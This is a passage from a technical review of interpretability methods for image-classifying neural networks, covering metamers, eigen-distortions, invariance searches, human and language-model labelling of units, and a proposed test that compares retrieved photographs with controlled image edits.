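The result for pixels is less informative because it partly follows from how the search measures distance. Darkening a whole picture changes every pixel value, while turning a cup slightly changes only some, so a search for large pixel distances will favour changes in brightness. The category units may also ignore many other changes that don't produce a large distance at any of the three stages.

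### Whether people recognise the results

If a network ignores the same changes as people, people should still recognise the object in a stretched picture. Tausani and colleagues tested this with 12 categories, this time using photographs as references. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a twentieth of a second and chose one of the categories. Six other network designs did the same task, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version.

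People recognised more of the pictures from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than from the standard one. But the two networks showed opposite trends with depth. For the adversarially trained network, people did best when the search had stretched the pixels and worst when it had stretched the deep layer. For the standard network, they did best with the deep layer. The other networks showed similar trends:

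| Network searched | Stretched stage | Accuracy of standard networks | Accuracy of adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixels | 39.7% | 22.4% |
| Standard | Middle layer | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Standard | Deep layer | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Pixels | 84.3% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Middle layer | 72.2% | 85.7% |
| Adversarially trained | Deep layer | 72.1% | 88.8% |

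Guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. For the adversarially trained network, the other networks' accuracy fell from the pixels to the middle layer but no further, so the decline with depth is clearer in people.

The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes a network's tolerance of pixel changes more like people's, but helps less with the more abstract changes found in deep layers. This may be because the training uses small changes to pixel values. The pattern also appeared in ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but not with another form of adversarial training, which limits the change to each colour value instead of the total Euclidean change. Other networks trained that way recognised the resulting pictures equally well or better as the stretched stage got deeper.

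### Metamers

Stretch-and-Squeeze holds one unit's response nearly constant, whereas an earlier method holds the responses of a whole layer constant and otherwise lets the picture change freely. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call the resulting pictures model metamers. The name comes from research on human vision, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow.

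To make a metamer, a program adjusts random noise until every unit in a layer has nearly the same activation as it does for a photograph. Texture synthesis is similar, but only the Gram matrix has to match. In a network whose layers run in sequence, matching one layer also matches all the later ones, though the earlier layers can differ. The network therefore assigns the metamer to the same category as the photograph.

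Feather and colleagues made metamers for several layers of ten networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People got worse at recognising metamers from deeper layers and were close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, so a preference for texture doesn't explain the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs.

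These results complicate the claim that deep layers respond to object category. A deep layer can group photographs of dogs together and still respond to a noise-like picture almost exactly as it does to a dog. Saying that the layer responds to dogs may therefore describe it well for photographs but not for all possible pictures. Searching a collection of photographs can't show this because the collection doesn't include the noise-like pictures.

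Other networks usually couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers of standard networks either, which suggests that each network ignores some changes that other networks don't. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by making metamers that matched several networks. They adjusted each picture for ten steps to match one network, then ten steps to match the next, and so on. This produced recognisable metamers with four convolutional networks, even from layers 80% of the way through, but not with four standard transformers. Recognisable here means that networks, not people, gave the metamer and the photograph the same category.

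Metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze give opposite trends for the standard ResNet-50 as the target layer gets deeper. When Tausani and colleagues compared the methods on the same photographs, standard networks recognised 93.9% of metamers from the middle layer and 31.0% from the deep layer. For stretched pictures, accuracy rose from 47.6% for the middle layer to 77.9% for the deep layer. Matching a deeper layer leaves more of the earlier processing free to change, so the picture can become less recognisable. Stretching a deeper layer favours changes that strongly affect that layer, and these may be more meaningful to people.

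The difference has two other possible explanations. Stretch-and-Squeeze builds its pictures with a generator trained on natural images, while metamers start from noise with no such restriction. The deep-layer metamers may also have been poor matches. In the standard network's deep layer, their average distance from the original photographs was 357, only slightly less than the 385 between photographs of the same category. In the adversarially trained network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239.

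### Eigen-distortions

Metamers and stretched pictures can differ greatly from the original. For very small changes, a calculation can find the most and least noticeable ones without trying many pictures. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) bases this calculation on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect each small change from a layer's noisy responses.

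Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for picture $x$, and suppose each response $r$ is $f(x)$ plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. If $p(r\mid x)$ is the probability density of the response, the Fisher information matrix is

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(r\mid x)}{\partial x}\right)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(r\mid x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\right].$$

For normally distributed noise, $\log p(r\mid x)$ is $-\tfrac12\|r-f(x)\|^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient is $A^\top(r-f(x))$, where $A=\partial f/\partial x$ is the table of how much each activation changes with each pixel. The noise $r-f(x)$ is independent across units with variance 1, so averaging leaves

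$$J(x)=A^\top A.$$

A small change of size $\alpha$ in direction $e$ moves the layer's activations by a squared distance of about $\alpha^2 e^\top J e$. This distance is largest along the eigenvector of $J$ with the largest eigenvalue and smallest along the one with the smallest eigenvalue. The researchers call these directions eigen-distortions. The predicted threshold for noticing a change along an eigenvector is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

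Take a picture with two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a layer with two units that output $3(p_2-p_1)$ and $p_1+p_2$. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by the same amount is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 18, and brightening both equally is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The ratio of the eigenvalues is 9, and its square root is 3, so the layer predicts that a change in overall brightness must be three times as large as a change in contrast for people to notice it.

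For a real picture, $J$ is too large to store, but a program can multiply a pattern by it. Repeated multiplication brings the pattern closer to the most noticeable direction. Starting from (1, 0) in the example, one multiplication gives (10, −8) and the next gives (164, −160), whose two changes are nearly equal and opposite. A similar procedure finds the least noticeable direction.

Berardino and colleagues calculated eigen-distortions for six layers of VGG-16 and six photographs. Ten people saw each photograph with and without a distortion and chose the more distorted version. If a layer resembled human vision, the distortion it responds to least would have to be much stronger than the one it responds to most before people noticed it. Early layers came closer to this than deep ones. The distortions that deep layers respond to most were easier for people to see than those from early layers,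 but so were most of the distortions that deep layers respond to least. Deep layers therefore ignore some changes that people easily see. This agrees with the metamer results, but the evidence comes from tiny changes to ordinary photographs.

In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about which layers are most like human vision. They changed the Gram matrices of a photograph at three depths of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and measured how large each change had to be before people noticed it. People were less sensitive to changes in the shallow layer's statistics than in the deep layer's, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the shallow layer matches human vision less well. The two studies used different networks, and Gram matrices discard position while eigen-distortions depend on it, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

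Eigen-distortions are reliable only for very small changes, because $A$ changes with the picture. They also describe only one layer at a time. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to find the pair of distortions that best separates a set of layers. For layers from AlexNet and ResNet-50, one distortion was concentrated in detailed parts of the picture and the other in smooth parts. AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to the first and ResNet-50 to the second, most clearly in late layers. Training on Stylized ImageNet didn't change this division. But when the set included adversarially trained networks, the best pair of distortions separated the layers by how their networks were trained instead of by network design. A layer's depth is therefore not enough to predict which small changes it will respond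 to.

### Invariance in early layers

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found a great deal of invariance in the early layers of VGG-19, which suggests that invariance doesn't simply grow with depth. They were looking for units like the complex cells in the brain's first visual area, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction wherever the dark and bright bands fall. Simple cells respond only when the bands are in the right place. An ordinary search for the image that most activates a cell misses this main difference, because it gives a similar set of stripes for both types.

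The researchers therefore searched for several pictures at once, rewarding them for activating the unit and for differing from one another:

$$L=\sum_i y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\neq j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the unit's activation, $P$ is the probability of the picture under a model of natural images, and $d$ is the distance between two pictures in the preceding layer. The last term uses the smallest distance because the average can be high even when many of the pictures are identical. For a complex cell, half the pictures could show one set of stripes and the other half its opposite, with nothing in between.

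Units in VGG-19's fifth convolutional layer, an early one, respond to patches only 24 pixels wide, according to the recursion for receptive fields. For every unit, the smallest distance between pictures could at least double while the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum. For some units, the distance grew 100-fold. Units with random weights were much less invariant, so the invariance came from training.

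The units ranged from ones that behaved like texture detectors to ones that behaved like shape detectors. One texture-like unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, wherever the lines fell and whichever way they ran. Another unit, more like a shape detector, responded only when there was a circle in the lower half of its field, but tolerated changes in the circle's colour and size. Across the early layers, units that tolerated shifts tended not to tolerate local deformation, and tolerance of shifts tended to fall with depth. We would expect it to rise if every kind of invariance grew with depth.

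In ResNet-50 layers with similar receptive fields, units tolerated local deformation, but almost none tolerated shifts of a pattern, whereas VGG-19's texture detectors did. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and were about equally accurate, so the training task and the size of the receptive fields can't explain this difference. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the difference may explain why VGG networks work better than residual networks for texture synthesis. It also means that a description of VGG-19's early layers may not apply to another classifier at the same depth.

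### How the image generator restricts a search

A search can find only pictures that its image generator can produce. The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze has 4,096 adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 in the picture, so most combinations of pixels are out of reach. The generator was also trained on natural images, which narrows the results further. Pictures that strongly activate units in standard networks often contain fine, noise-like patterns, but the pictures from Stretch-and-Squeeze did not. The lack of these patterns makes the pictures easier to interpret, but it also means the search can't show that a unit ignores them.

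Tausani and colleagues chose an older generator because more powerful ones might add photorealistic details that early and middle layers don't encode. The older generator may also be biased, because its designers built it on features from a convolutional network. Xiao and Kreiman suggest in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) that this may make it unusually suitable for searching similar networks. The same search might work less well with another generator, or with a network with very different features.

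Experiments on the monkey brain show that the choice of image generator can change the result of a search. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compares a generator that produces textures without coherent objects with one that produces realistic objects. The best pictures for one neuron often looked different in the two searches, though they shared important local features. Neurons in the early and middle visual areas V1 and V4 matched the texture generator better, while those in the posterior inferior temporal cortex matched both. A researcher who used only the object generator might have concluded that an early neuron preferred part of an object, when a texture would have activated it more effectively.

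Restrictions can also make a network seem more like human vision than it is. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided them when making metamers. When they added a preference for smooth pictures as a test, people recognised more of the metamers from a standard AlexNet, although the network hadn't changed. The recognition scores for Stretch-and-Squeeze are therefore less useful as absolute measures than for comparing stages or networks, since every search used the same generator. Those comparisons could still be biased if the generator suits some stages better than others. Repeating the searches with a second, unrelated generator would help show which changes come from the network.

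## How reliably people and programs can name a property from images

Tausani and colleagues looked at the pictures and chose the names "texture" and "viewpoint" for the changes their searches found. Researchers usually name what a unit responds to in a similar way. They run a large collection of photographs through the network, pick out the few that activate the unit most strongly, and look for something those photographs share. For a convolutional channel, they usually average the activations over all positions before ranking the photographs. They may also use feature visualization, in which a program starts from noise and builds a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

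### How inspection goes wrong

This method can produce a wrong or incomplete name for several reasons:

- Properties occur together in photographs, like the geese and green lawns in the nearest-neighbour searches, so a name may pick out the wrong one.
- Only the extremes are visible. The top nine pictures out of 50,000 are 0.018% of the collection. A unit might respond most strongly to fire engines and a little less strongly to anything red, but the top nine would show only fire engines.
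- One unit may respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, give an example from a late layer of ResNet-50. The unit's average activation was 3.18 for generated pictures of Weimaraner dogs and 2.71 for dial telephones, but only 0.87 for "canine". Either the unit responds to two unrelated things, or the dogs and telephones share a visual property that neither name describes.
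- The property may have no everyday name. English has words for stripes, dots and honeycombs, but few for the way a pattern changes across a picture. It is then tempting to name the object that carries the pattern instead.

Looking at more pictures, including some with moderate activations, helps with the second and third problems. It doesn't help much with the first, because geese and lawns will still occur together in the additional pictures.

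### Choosing the more activating picture

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well reference pictures help people predict what activates a channel of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the channel and nine from the opposite extreme. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, they thought would activate the channel strongly. The references were photographs in one condition and synthetic pictures from feature visualization in another, and a third condition had no references.

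| Reference pictures | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 91% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 72% |
| None | Close to 50% | Not tested |

The researchers included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than synthetic pictures designed to show what a channel responds to. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic pictures when people saw only one strongly activating reference and none from the other extreme, compared with 50% for guessing.

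The first experiment covered 45 channels from nine layers, and the second covered 80 channels from five layers. Participants were fairly accurate in most layers, whether the channels responded to stripes and colours or to parts of objects. In the second experiment, 13 people with no expertise in neural networks did about as well as the 10 experts. Participants did not do significantly better on channels that researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

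These results are, by design, close to a best case. In each pair, one photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 by activation, and the other was among the 20 lowest. The experiment therefore shows that people can often tell the extremes apart, but not how well they would do with two photographs from the middle of the range.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 follow-up, compared nine networks using the same kind of task. It reports that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. The newest networks seemed harder to understand than older ones.

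### Why a correct choice doesn't supply a name

Suppose a channel responds to green. Its top pictures show football pitches, forest paths and frogs on leaves, and its bottom pictures show grey offices. The two new photographs are a cow in a meadow and a wooden desk. People will choose the cow whether they think the property is "green", "outdoors" or "plants". A pair showing a green car in a garage and a brown desert would distinguish "green" from "outdoors", but a pair taken from the two extremes seldom will.

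People can also choose correctly without having any property in mind, because one photograph looks more like the references. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly and couldn't explain how they had done it. The channels that people found difficult tended to have varied reference pictures or features that matched no human concept. Sometimes it was unclear which of several similarities mattered. Participants never had to name the property in the main task, so 92% accuracy in choosing does not mean that they could name 92% of the properties.

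### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated this task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a program tuned to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a new picture $q$, let $s(q,E)$ be its average similarity to the pictures in $E$, and define

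$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the strongly activating new picture and $q^-$ the other one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-))/\tau}}.$$

The score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of new pictures. The constant $\tau$ adjusts the program's confidence to match people's accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues give a value of 0.16 and write it as a multiplier, but the formula here divides by it. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 would cap the score at about 0.65, and many of their scores are higher.

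Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and $q^-$ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.2 and $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.1. Their difference of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.87.

The scores correlated with human results at 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across networks. Because the human results vary randomly, even a perfect program would have reached only about 0.82 across units. The researchers used the score to predict which untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would be easiest and hardest, then tested 236 people on them. People did better on the units predicted to be easiest than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on those predicted to be hardest.

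Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5.

The scores were high in the first layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily after that and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tended to score higher, perhaps because each unit in a wider layer responds to fewer unrelated things. However, width often varies with depth, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

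In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand.

The score measures whether a unit's top pictures look like one another and unlike its bottom pictures, and it involves no naming. A unit whose top pictures show geese on lawns would score well whether it responds to geese, grass or some other property. The scores therefore indicate which units are likely to show a consistent pattern when inspected, but not whether the name someone gives that pattern is right.

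### A name that passed further tests

Inspecting images can produce good hypotheses. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. The researchers didn't expect such units, and the property had no ordinary name. They proposed one after looking at synthetic pictures that strongly activated the units. When they generated several different pictures for one unit, all of them showed the contrast between high and low spatial frequency.

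They next looked at the photographs that activated the units most strongly. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a microphone's metal mesh or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. The name "object boundary" would also fit these pictures, but it was too narrow because the units also responded to the border between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, where the frequency changes within a single object.

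For the third check, the researchers drew artificial patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the patterns and varied the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. Unlike the top photographs, these patterns contained no objects, and they showed how the response changed as the property varied.

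Finally, the researchers examined the weights connecting the units to earlier layers. The strongest connections came from two groups of units, one that seemed to respond to high frequencies and one to low frequencies. They took a weighted combination of the units in each group and tested it on patterns with a single frequency. Each combination responded to the expected frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation.

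The arrangement of the weights explains how the detectors work. In a simplified version, let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the responses of the high-frequency group on the left and right, and $l_L$ and $l_R$ those of the low-frequency group. A detector for fine detail on the left calculates

$$h_L-h_R-l_L+l_R$$

and replaces negative results with zero.

| Picture | $h_L$ | $h_R$ | $l_L$ | $l_R$ | Detector's output |
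|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers on the left, blur on the right | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Feathers everywhere | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blur on the left, feathers on the right | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. The researchers found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all about 30% of the way through the network.

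The name is well supported because the four checks used different evidence, and several could have contradicted it. It is incomplete, though, because the high-frequency group also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, and some connections didn't fit the two groups neatly.

### Labels written by language models

Checking 15 units this way takes a lot of work, and a network can have many thousands, so researchers use language models to write labels automatically. Some of these labels describe the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of individual units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are meant to be zero for any one picture. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in their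 score between the original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

In a 2024 project, a sparse autoencoder produced features from CLIP's output for 1.4 million pictures. Google's Gemini model then labeled each feature, based on the pictures that activated it most and a generated picture that showed its effect. One person reviewed 200 randomly sampled labels and rated 63% of them as good or great. This rating doesn't measure how well the labels predicted a feature's response to other pictures.

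Checking a label only against the pictures that activate a unit most can't reveal that the label is too general. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit responds only to pets, so the dogs and the cat activate it. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit. Overlap, or the Jaccard index, is the share of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the label, out of all those that do either.

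| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the property is "pet". Someone who sees only the activating pictures can judge a label's recall, which is the share of those pictures it describes, but "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the label that cause activation, and "dog" and "cat" both get perfect scores on it. Only overlap, which counts both kinds of error, gives "pet" a higher score than the other three labels.

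Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 methods of scoring labels. They took a correct label and either removed a random half of the pictures marked as fitting it or added random pictures until the number had doubled. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed, including overlap and the correlation between the label and the unit's activations over all pictures. Correlation failed when half of the test pictures were those that activated the unit most strongly and the other half were random. Researchers often use this mixture to save time.

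Other evaluations ask a language model to predict activations from a label, then compare the predictions with the real values. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) did this for InternVL 2.5, which processes both pictures and text. The average score was 0.148 for visual units, 0.194 for text units and 0.185 for units that respond to both. The score for visual units fell only slightly, to 0.132, when the language model wrote their labels from random examples instead of the most strongly activating ones. However, the test used only strongly activating examples, so it couldn't measure whether the labels distinguished those examples from ordinary pictures.

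Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, divided each picture into 16 patches and used a program to caption each patch. A language model used the captions from five top pictures to name a sparse autoencoder feature. It then predicted the feature's activation for every patch of five other top pictures and five random ones. The average correlation between the predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset.

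A feature with a low score may still have a clear meaning, because captions lose visual detail and the language model may predict poorly. The high scores may be inflated, because the test mixed top and random pictures, which Oikarinen and colleagues warn against.

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave 16 people a similar task for two features. Most people named them "branches" and "water", much as the language model did, but they predicted the activations less well, with average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. So people can agree on a feature's name and still have trouble predicting which patches will activate it. Borowski's participants could likewise choose the right picture without having to name anything.

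### When a generated picture confirms the wrong label

A program can also test a label by generating pictures of it. In *LINE*, a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The language model is then given the scores of earlier labels and proposes another, for ten rounds. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the final labels with those from three other methods, using late layers of several networks.

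| Method | Success with generated pictures | Correlation over ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The first measure is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a comparison picture does, so guessing would give 0.5. The second is the correlation between the unit's activations and another program's estimate of how well each photograph fits the label. Describe-and-Dissect ranked last on the first measure but second on the correlation, although a software bug affected its results for vision transformers.

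LINE's correlation was very low even though its labels nearly always produced pictures that strongly activated the units. One likely reason is that a label such as "Weimaraner" describes some of a unit's strongest activations but is little help in predicting how the unit responds to the thousands of photographs without a Weimaraner. The estimates of how well photographs fit the labels are also imperfect. Combining LINE's three best labels for each unit raised the correlation to 0.072, which suggests that single labels leave out part of what the units respond to.

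Generated pictures are especially risky evidence for shallow layers. LINE's success rate with them stayed above 0.8 at every depth tested, even though its search starts from the names of ImageNet categories. But a unit that responds to orange could get the label "tiger" and pass the test, because generated tigers would reliably activate it, even though the label names an object instead of a colour. Zaigrajew and colleagues themselves warn that a single readable label can give a false sense of understanding.

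Written descriptions of neurons in the monkey brain have similar strengths and limits. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used computer models of neurons to test descriptions of what they respond to. Pictures generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons in V4 above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random pictures. Descriptions of what suppresses neurons in V1 were less successful, which suggests that written descriptions can leave out simple visual properties as well as complex ones. A strong response to a generated picture also doesn't show which of the picture's properties caused it.

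Some systems, such as MAIA, let a language model edit pictures to test its own labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead matched autoencoder features to properties that people had marked in photographs, then checked the matches on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one property. They found that giving an autoencoder more features could make its responses to these differences match the labels less well, and that moderate sizes worked best.

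## A test that compares retrieved images with controlled modifications

Retrieved images show which properties accompany a strong response, but not which of them cause it. Controlled modifications show what changes a layer's activations, but not whether those changes explain why the layer singles out certain images. A fuller test applies both methods to the same layer and compares the results:

1. Choose a score for the layer and retrieve the photographs with the highest and lowest scores.
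2. Measure candidate properties and correlate each with the score, holding the others fixed.
3. Modify fresh photographs one property at a time, at several strengths, and record how the activations move.
4. Check whether each modification moves photographs towards the top group, towards the bottom group or in some unrelated direction.

### Retrieving and measuring

The score can be any single number computed from the layer's activations for a photograph, such as the average activation of one channel, the similarity to a query, or the position along the direction in which the activations vary most. The experimenter chooses the score before looking at any retrieved pictures, because otherwise they may be tempted to try scores until one gives a group that is easy to name. They then split the photographs at random into two halves, using one for retrieval and for choosing candidate properties,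 and keeping the other for the modifications.

Averaging each channel over all positions usually helps. Without this step, shuffling a picture's patches would change many activations just by moving them to other places in the grid.

Measure the candidate properties on a random sample of photographs, not only on the extremes. If $r_{sp}$ is the correlation between the score $s$ and property $p$, the correlation with another property $q$ held fixed is

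$$r_{sp\cdot q}=\frac{r_{sp}-r_{sq}\,r_{pq}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sq}^2)(1-r_{pq}^2)}}.$$

Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with greenness and 0.8 with fine detail, and greenness and detail have a correlation of 0.5 because grass and leaves are both green and detailed. With detail held fixed, the score's correlation with greenness falls to (0.5 − 0.4)/0.52 = 0.19. For more than two properties, a linear regression of the score on all of them estimates the effect of each with the others held fixed. Both methods control only for properties that were measured.

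### Modifying fresh photographs

The photographs to modify should come from the unused half and have middling scores, so that an edit can raise or lower the score. The top photographs are a poor choice because their high scores are partly due to accidental details, and almost any edit that disturbs those details will lower the scores.

Applying each modification at perhaps five strengths, from barely visible to severe, can show whether a response starts only above some threshold or levels off once the edit has removed most of the property.

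Rotating every hue by half the colour circle turns orange into blue and blue into orange, so the movements of different photographs may cancel. Shifting every hue towards green avoids this cancellation.

### The agreement formula

Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activations for photograph $x$, and let $T_jx$ be the photograph after modification $j$. With angle brackets for averages, define

$$v=\langle f(x)\rangle_{\text{top}}-\langle f(x)\rangle_{\text{bottom}},\qquad u_j=\langle f(T_jx)-f(x)\rangle_{\text{fresh}}.$$

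The vector $v$ points from the bottom group to the top group, and $u_j$ is the average shift that the modification causes. Their agreement is the cosine

$$A_j=\frac{u_j\cdot v}{\|u_j\|\,\|v\|}.$$

An agreement near 1 means that the modification moves the photographs' activations towards the top group, and an agreement near −1 means towards the bottom group. An agreement near 0 means that little of the movement, however large, is along the direction that separates the groups.

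The cosine ignores the length of the shift, so a tiny shift can have high agreement. The share of the gap that the modification crosses, $u_j\cdot v/\|v\|^2$, shows whether the shift is large enough to matter. It is 100% if the average shift covers the whole distance between the groups in the direction of $v$.

Averaging can also hide a response. If a modification moves half the photographs one way and half the opposite way, $u_j$ is zero even though the layer is sensitive to the change. The layer's sensitivity, calculated from the distance each photograph moves, reveals such cases.

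The score itself is also worth recording, because a modification can reproduce something that accompanies a high score without raising the score. Suppose the score is the activation of the first of two channels, but both channels differ between the groups, so $v=(6,8)$. A modification with $u_j=(0,5)$ has an agreement of 40/50 = 0.8 but doesn't change the score.

### A worked example with invented numbers

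In this example, a shallow layer and a deep layer have three channels each. The top photographs for the shallow layer show gravel, grass and leaves, and the bottom ones show fog and bare walls. The top photographs for the deep layer show geese on lawns, and the bottom ones show grey offices. The candidate properties are fine detail and greenness, which again have a correlation of 0.5.

| Layer | Property | Correlation with score | With the other property held fixed |
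|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Fine detail | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Shallow | Greenness | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Deep | Fine detail | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Deep | Greenness | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The shallow layer's average activations are (9, 6, 5) for the top group and (3, 3, 3) for the bottom group, so $v=(6,3,2)$, with length 7. In the deep layer they are (3, 6, 9) and (2, 2, 1), so $v=(1,4,8)$, with length 9. The modifications are blur, a hue shift towards green, and patch shuffling.

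| Layer | Modification | Average shift $u_j$ | Length of shift | Agreement | Share of gap crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Blur | (−4, −2, −4) | 6 | −0.90 | −78% |
| Shallow | Hue shift | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0.38 | 16% |
| Shallow | Patch shuffling | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.86 | 12% |
| Deep | Blur | (−2, −1, −2) | 3 | −0.81 | −27% |
| Deep | Hue shift | (2, 2, −1) | 3 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Deep | Patch shuffling | (−2, −3, −6) | 7 | −0.98 | −77% |

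For blur in the shallow layer, $u_j\cdot v$ is −24 − 6 − 8 = −38. Dividing this by 6 × 7 gives −0.90, and dividing it by 7² gives −78%.

The retrieved images and the controlled modifications are both evidence that the shallow layer responds to fine detail. Detailed photographs score higher, and removing detail moves photographs most of the way towards the bottom group. Greenness plays a smaller role, if any. Patch shuffling's agreement is nearly as strong as blur's, but shuffling moves photographs across only 12% of the gap, and the sharp seams between patches could cause even that movement.

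Greenness correlates with the deep layer's score but fails the modification test. Shifting the hue moves the activations exactly as far as blurring does, so the layer responds to hue. But the movement is almost at right angles to $v$, so making photographs greener doesn't make them more like the top group. Greenness probably correlates with the score because geese often stand on grass, but nobody measured whether a photograph contained a goose. Replacing the lawn with sand, and separately replacing the goose with more lawn, would test this explanation.

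Blur shows the opposite mismatch in the deep layer. Fine detail hardly correlates with the score when greenness is held fixed, but blurring lowers the score by 27% of the gap, perhaps because it removes the goose's eyes and feathers. A property can therefore be necessary for a strong response even if it doesn't distinguish the top photographs.

The table of correlations has no row for patch shuffling because all ordinary photographs have their parts in order. Retrieval can't show that a layer depends on a property that all the photographs share, but modifying the photographs can.

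### Concept activation vectors

Both $v$ and $u_j$ are closely related to concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To make one for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

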